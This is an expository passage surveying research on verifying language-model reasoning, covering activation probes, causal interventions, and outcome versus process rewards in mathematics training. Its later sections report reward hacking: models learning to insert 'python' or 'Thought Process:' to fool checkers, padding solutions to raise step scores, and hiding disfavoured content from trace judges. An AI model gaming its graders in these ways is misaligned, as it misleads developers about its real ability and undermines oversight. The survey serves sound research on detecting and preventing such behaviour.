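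Cutting a trace after every sentence takes many extra runs, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the settled state from the model's activations. In one test on competition problems, stopping it at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

A model can settle on an answer it hasn't justified. The model behind Trace B, for example, might settle on 100 as soon as it guesses the square rule, even though it hasn't proved the rule.

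### What a successful probe may be detecting

A probe can also predict a model's final answer correctly just because the model is about to write it. Immediately before a model writes a name or a number, its activations have to contain that name or number. If it is the final answer, the probe will seem to detect a decision.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) distinguished a model's final answer from the candidate it was about to write by probing its activations just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. On a synthetic reasoning task, their probe for Qwen3.5-4B identified the next candidate 97% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. But with Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to detect than the next candidate.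 The model, the task and the probe all differed, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Because either one can be easier to detect, a study of early answers needs both probes.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that simple probes on single tokens predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B little better than chance. Probes that combined the activations of many tokens succeeded, and on easy general-knowledge questions they could predict the answer almost from the start of the trace.

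Other probes predict whether an answer will be right. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained one on traces from two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) working on hard mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 81% for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, scored 78% and 77%. Using the activations improved the score, but by less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful lead.

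The probe did worst on wrong traces that could still have succeeded until a particular step ruined them, which are the failures a grader would most like to catch. The researchers identified these traces by sampling continuations from many points in each wrong trace. For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the traces identified this way as at least 50% likely to be correct. No single probe located the step that ruined the trace better than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length.

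Another problem is that the training labels record only whether the final answer was right, so such a probe, like an outcome reward, can miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

### Information that is present and information that is used

When a model reads "36+59", its activations must contain both numbers in some form. A powerful enough probe could learn to add their last digits itself, and its success would show nothing about how the model adds. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes accurately detected properties that the model didn't need for its task. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

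In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied multi-digit addition in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found that probes could detect the carries. He then used a stricter test, trying to change a carry inside the model. For example, in 245 + 132 = 377, nothing carries into the tens column. If an intervention makes the model act as if a 1 had been carried there, the model should answer 387. An answer of 378 or 487 would show only that the intervention disturbed something.

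Pushing the activations in the direction the probe found did not reliably control the carry. Dalton also trained a method to find the part of the activations that holds the carry and swap it between two sums. This gave the predicted answer for at most 8 of 64 pairs. Copying whole activations gave it for none. The carries were present in the activations, but nobody has shown that the model uses them in the form the probes detected. The model may spread the information over many places, or add without anything like a carry, as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest. Dalton may also have intervened in the wrong place.

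A looser test can give a much more impressive result. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on grade-school problems. They told each model to answer without showing any steps, but in one layer they replaced the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a token in a trace for the same problem. For over 99% of the problems, at least one such transplant led to the right answer, even though some of the traces had ended in a wrong one. Without a transplant, the models were right 9% and 20% of the time.

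As in pass@N, only one attempt has to succeed, and the researchers made many. They tried every token of the trace in about half of the layers, which allows some 1,600 attempts for a trace of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers. When they replaced the activations behind successful transplants with random numbers of the same overall size, 21% still led to the right answer. The rest of the effect depends on the real activations, but those may not have contained the solution. In the Llama model, transplants from verbs worked 42% of the time and those from calculated results only 19%, and transplants from words tended to make the model write out its working after all. Many of the transplants may therefore have prompted the model to solve the problem from scratch.

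A convincing intervention therefore starts with a specific prediction, like the 387 in the carry example. Researchers should report how often the prediction comes true across all attempts, check that the rest of the answer stays the same, and compare the result with random changes of the same size. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with the 9-and-9 feature in the citation passes the first of these tests very well, but it is only one example.

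### How far this is from checking a proof

The studies cover small models or easy mathematics, and usually both:

| Study | Parameters | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Dalton | 7 billion | sums of numbers with up to six digits |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | grade school |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | 8 billion | short expressions, grade school |
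| Subhnil and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | hard problems with known answers |
| Scalena and colleagues | 14 to 26 billion | competition problems with short answers |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | grade school to AIME, as multiple choice |
| Boppana and colleagues | 120 and 671 billion | none as a separate set; general knowledge and science |

Almost all of these methods need a label that a program can check, such as a final answer or a carry. A proof has no short answer to predict, and its most serious fault may be a missing inference. No activations correspond to a missing line, so a probe would have to learn from expert labels of gaps, which none of these studies had.

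Attribution graphs are also hard to apply to long proofs. Each graph explains one output token, and Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person usually needs one to two hours to understand it in broad terms. At one hour per token, a 5,000-token proof would take about two and a half years of full-time work. A grader could limit the work to the few tokens at key steps, but would first have to read the proof to find them.

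## Training on answers and training on steps

Developers can also use training to change how a model reasons, and they usually do it by rewarding right answers.

### What an outcome reward reinforces

Suppose a model tries the rectangle problem twenty times. The rectangle has a perimeter of 28 and a diagonal of 10, and a program rewards every attempt that gives the area as 48.

| Method | Attempts | Answers of 48 | Total weight | Weight per attempt |
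|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand (a + b)² | 8 | 6 | +1.2 | +0.15 |
| Assume whole-number sides | 6 | 6 | +2.4 | +0.40 |
| Other mistaken methods | 6 | 0 | −3.6 | −0.60 |

The average reward is 12/20 = 0.6, so each right answer gets a weight of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training makes the first two methods more likely, but it reinforces the false assumption more strongly. That assumption always gives the right answer here, 48, while two of the eight attempts at the valid method fail because of algebra slips.

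A varied set of problems would correct this habit, because assuming whole-number sides gives the wrong area when the perimeter is 24. It wouldn't correct the gap in Trace B, because the unproved rule there always gives the right answer.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the problem as a formula. If p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning and ε is the chance that an unsound attempt still gets the right answer, then

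average reward ≈ p + ε(1 − p)

In the example, p = 6/20 and ε = 6/14, which gives an average reward of 0.6. The average could rise to 0.8 because the share of sound attempts went from 30% to 65%, or because that share stayed at 30% and unsound attempts succeeded 71% of the time instead of 43%. A developer who sees only the rewards can't tell which has happened.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on grade-school problems, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. In the answer-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program kept those with the right answer, and the model trained on them. In the step-based version, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

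At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a trained scorer chose one. For each system, annotators then read 200 of the chosen solutions that had right answers and looked for the first major mistake in each.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
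| Answers | scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar answer accuracy, but the answer-trained model made many more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. In one example, chosen because it was bad, the model was working out how many face masks a man uses in two days and wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The exact rates are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

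Surprisingly, the scorer trained only to predict whether a solution's final answer was right agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with labels based on the final answer (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they used this scorer to choose which solutions the answer-trained model learned from, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

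They warn that this may depend on the subject, since wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. This is generally true of grade-school problems but much less so of olympiad problems. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions that reached the right answer had an error in their steps.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on competition problems with far more human labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly labeled solutions with wrong answers but high scores from their current process reward model, since each had to contain an error the model had missed. They estimate that each label was about 2.6 times as useful as it would have been if they had chosen solutions at random.

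The final process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Those two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained small scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers:

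- a verdict on each step, up to the first error
- one verdict on the whole solution, from the same large model
- a check of the final answer

Scorers trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts also beat those trained on answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, which an answer check labels as good. The result is fairly direct evidence that such solutions are harmful as training data. However, the researchers again measured the scorers only by right answers.

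### Two measures of what happens to the trace

A model can learn to write better steps without relying on them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the steps and the reliance on them before and after training with an outcome reward.

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), refines the test that cuts a trace short. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to answer after the first k of the trace's T tokens. Then

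CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, CIR ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 10% throughout the first half of the trace and 95% throughout the second half. Each token in the first half contributes 0.62 and each token in the second half contributes 0, so CIR is 0.31. If the probability had been 90% in the first half, CIR would be 0.003, because the model had nearly settled on its answer before writing anything.

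The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough information to determine an answer. Software deletes the final answer from the trace, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Neither measure requires the reasoning to be sound. Trace C gives the number of terms as twenty and their mean as 5, so a reader who follows it gets 100 with or without seeing the question. Its SR would be 1, although both numbers are wrong.

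Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters separately on 40 tasks, such as sorting words, rotating a grid of numbers and solving small sudokus. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

This is probably because the model didn't need to write anything to do some of these tasks. The researchers also trained it to answer without a trace. On the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with a trace, and on average slightly better. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, training with a trace raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up with the trace "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

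They found two remedies. One is to train the model to imitate good traces before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, imitating 64 traces written by o3-mini raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, although the traces did not include the answers.

The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

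reward = answer reward + β · CIR, or reward = answer reward + α · SR

With α or β equal to 1, accuracy stayed about the same, and rewarding one measure generally raised the other. A model could inflate its SR score by repeating the question in its trace, but scores also improved on a stricter version that removes such repetition. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the SR reward and measured the result, so part of the SR gain may reflect quirks in how it scores. The CIR gain doesn't have this weakness because CIR doesn't use a judge.

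These models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and few of the tasks were mathematical. The result was the opposite on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points there, so the 50-point threshold isn't a general rule. The study shows that training with an outcome reward can produce a trace that doesn't contribute to the answer, but this is probably less common on mathematics problems that a model can't solve without written working.

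### The case that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that an outcome reward already favours sound reasoning. Let p again be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and let α and β now be the chances that a sound and an unsound attempt get the right answer. With many attempts at a problem,

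average weight of sound attempts = (1 − p)(α − β)

average weight of unsound attempts = −p(α − β)

Their version also divides both values by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs. If α is greater than β, the first value is positive and the second is negative, so training should make sound reasoning more common.

The mathematics is right, but it only describes averages. In the rectangle example, α = 1 and β = 6/14, so sound attempts have an average weight of +0.4 and unsound ones −0.17. The unsound average is negative only because eight of the fourteen attempts got the wrong answer. The other six got the right answer by assuming whole-number sides, and each has a weight of +0.4, the same as a sound solution. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce flawed habits that happen to give right answers.

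The pressure also disappears once the model succeeds every time. If all twenty attempts give 48, the average reward is 1 and every weight is 0, whatever methods the model used.

To test their theory, Wen and colleagues use a version of pass@K, which they call CoT-pass@K, that requires a right answer and a correct trace in the same attempt. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, the chance that a random selection of K attempts includes at least one of them is

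CoT-pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. For the twenty rectangle attempts and K = 2, ordinary pass@2 is 85% and CoT-pass@2 is 52%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on answers. Earlier researchers had found that an untrained model catches up with a trained one on pass@K if both get enough attempts, and had concluded that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they checked only the answers. But when they also required a correct trace, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, and it had none on a set with many physics problems.

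The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters, and small judges often accept wrong steps. The researchers ran it several times on each trace, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. If the judge was more lenient towards the trained model's writing style, the advantage could still be smaller than it looks.

They also repeated the training themselves and checked the traces as it progressed. The share of right answers that had correct traces rose from the start of training. But on the easier training questions, almost all answers were right after 180 training steps, while a substantial fraction of the traces still contained flaws. The formula for the weights would predict this.

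Ye and colleagues report figures consistent with this. Claude judged that 26% of a Qwen model's correct answers had flawed reasoning before training, and 8% after training with an outcome reward alone. The two figures come from different problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. For mathematics, Wen and colleagues are probably right that training on answers makes reasoning sounder on average. But this training doesn't penalize an unsound method that reaches the right answer, or a gap in the reasoning that never changes the answer.

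### Rewarding a score from a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. They built the scorer in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem. The schemes target the unsound routes that the researchers had classified, for instance by requiring a solution to check that a rule applies before using it. The researchers dropped problems where Gemini's own answer didn't match the reference.
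2. Gemini used the schemes to score a range of solutions from 0 to 10.
3. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to reproduce Gemini's scores. Its score, divided by 10, became the reward.

The scorer was better than an existing process reward model at detecting solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, 98.2% of those it scored 0 were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it scored 10, the score that earns the full reward.

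The researchers trained the same small model twice on about 9,000 problems, changing only the reward. They then tested both versions on AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Training on the scores instead of answers raised the share of problems with at least one solution judged sound from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the share with at least one right answer from about 58% to 84%.

The mix of errors changed too:

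| Type of unsound solution | Trained on answers | Trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Rule used without checking that it applies | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps, in which a result appears with no derivation, fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, and Mang and colleagues think this is because the model wrote out more of its working and so had more chances to make them. This is still better for a reader, since a visible error is easier to find and fix than a missing derivation.

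The main weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, scored the training examples and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to overlook some kind of gap, the model could learn to leave that gap and the evaluation would miss it. Human checks found no sign that Gemini favoured the new model's solutions, which makes a large bias unlikely. The study also can't separate the benefit of marking schemes from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model, because it didn't test Gemini as a scorer without the schemes.

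### Using step scores to choose the training examples

Ye and colleagues keep the outcome reward and use step scores only to decide which attempts the model learns from. They average the scores a process reward model gives to the steps of each attempt, then use these averages to rank the attempts with right answers separately from those with wrong ones.

In the rectangle example, the method might keep ten of the twenty attempts. It would take the five right answers with the highest average step scores and five wrong answers. One version picks the wrong answers at random, and another picks those with the lowest step scores. The method also ranks solutions lower if they have only one step or too many.

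A more obvious approach is to add the average step score to the reward. The table compares the methods' accuracy on five sets of problems, using the better version of the filter for each model.

| Model | Answers only | Step scores in the reward | Step scores as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

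Adding step scores to the reward worked worse than ignoring them. The model learned to write long, repetitive solutions, because many easy steps raise the average score. With the filter, the reward still depends only on the answer, so adding easy steps can't raise it.

The improvement in reasoning was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that 6% of right answers had flawed reasoning after training with the filter, compared with 8% without it. In a separate test, discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest scores removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would remove 50%, so the scores helped only moderately. Averaging the step scores may be part of the problem, since the mean also ranked the unsound rectangle solution above the sound one.

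### Provers that check their own work

The filter needs a known answer, so it can't be used to train a model to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a verifier to find faults in proofs and rewarding a proof-writing model when the verifier rates its proofs highly. The proof-writing model also learns to look for faults in its own draft and fix them before submitting the final version.

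Just as a solution can reach the correct answer through unsound steps, a verifier can correctly give a bad proof a low mark but justify the mark with a fault that isn't there. The system therefore includes a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults are real. Imaginary faults matter because a model that tries to fix one may damage a sound proof.

As the proofs get better, their errors get harder to find. The developers then use more computing power to check each proof and use the results as new training labels, without human annotators. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics. However, a proof with an error that the verifier misses every time would be labeled correct, so people still need to check samples of the proofs.

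### Results that depend on the model

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that 44 of the 46 that trained a model used a Qwen model. In one study they describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers still disagree about whether the gains come from memorised problems, the training method or abilities the model already had. An improvement in a Qwen model on an older set of problems is therefore weak evidence for a new reward unless the study also compares that reward with a random one.

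Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar difference between model families. When trained on only eight mathematics problems, a small Llama model quickly learned to get them right but improved much less on new ones than the Qwen models did. According to a model judge, many of the Llama model's right answers came with traces that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

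Reinforcement learning worked better when the model had first been trained to imitate full reasoning traces, as Yu and colleagues also found. Training it to imitate only the final written solutions to the same 43,500 problems did not help when the reinforcement learning used eight problems. The best results came from a model that had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand.

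### Errors that a model can exploit

A reward that comes from a judge includes the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad solutions and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones. If these mistakes are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A judge that accepts 20% of unsound solutions and rejects 10% of sound ones has J = 0.7, so the model should learn at roughly 70% of the normal rate. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse.

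Random mistakes in the rewards often do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. A Qwen model still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

A checker's mistakes that follow a pattern are much more dangerous if the model can produce the pattern. In an experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, over 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept.

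Step scores have the same weakness. In one study that used a process reward model as the reward, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the solutions, which means much of what the model had learned was wording. In another such study, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%.

A judge's average error rate is a poor guide to whether its verdicts are safe to use as a training reward. For example, Mittal and Arike found that o4-mini tended to miss errors in wordy steps with few symbols. A model rewarded according to o4-mini's verdicts could learn to write all its doubtful steps in that style.

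Judges can also become less accurate during training, because the model starts to produce solutions unlike those developers tested the judge on. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Developers should therefore have people grade a sample of the model's solutions at several points during training. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human grades don't, the model is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

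More detailed feedback isn't always better, either. In early runs for *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) got 31% accuracy with a model judge that gave partial credit for steps, and 34% with a plain outcome reward. With about 100 test problems, the difference could easily be chance, but the judge clearly didn't help much.

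Rewarding or penalising the content of a reasoning trace can make it less informative, because a model may learn to leave out whatever the judge dislikes while still reasoning in the same way.
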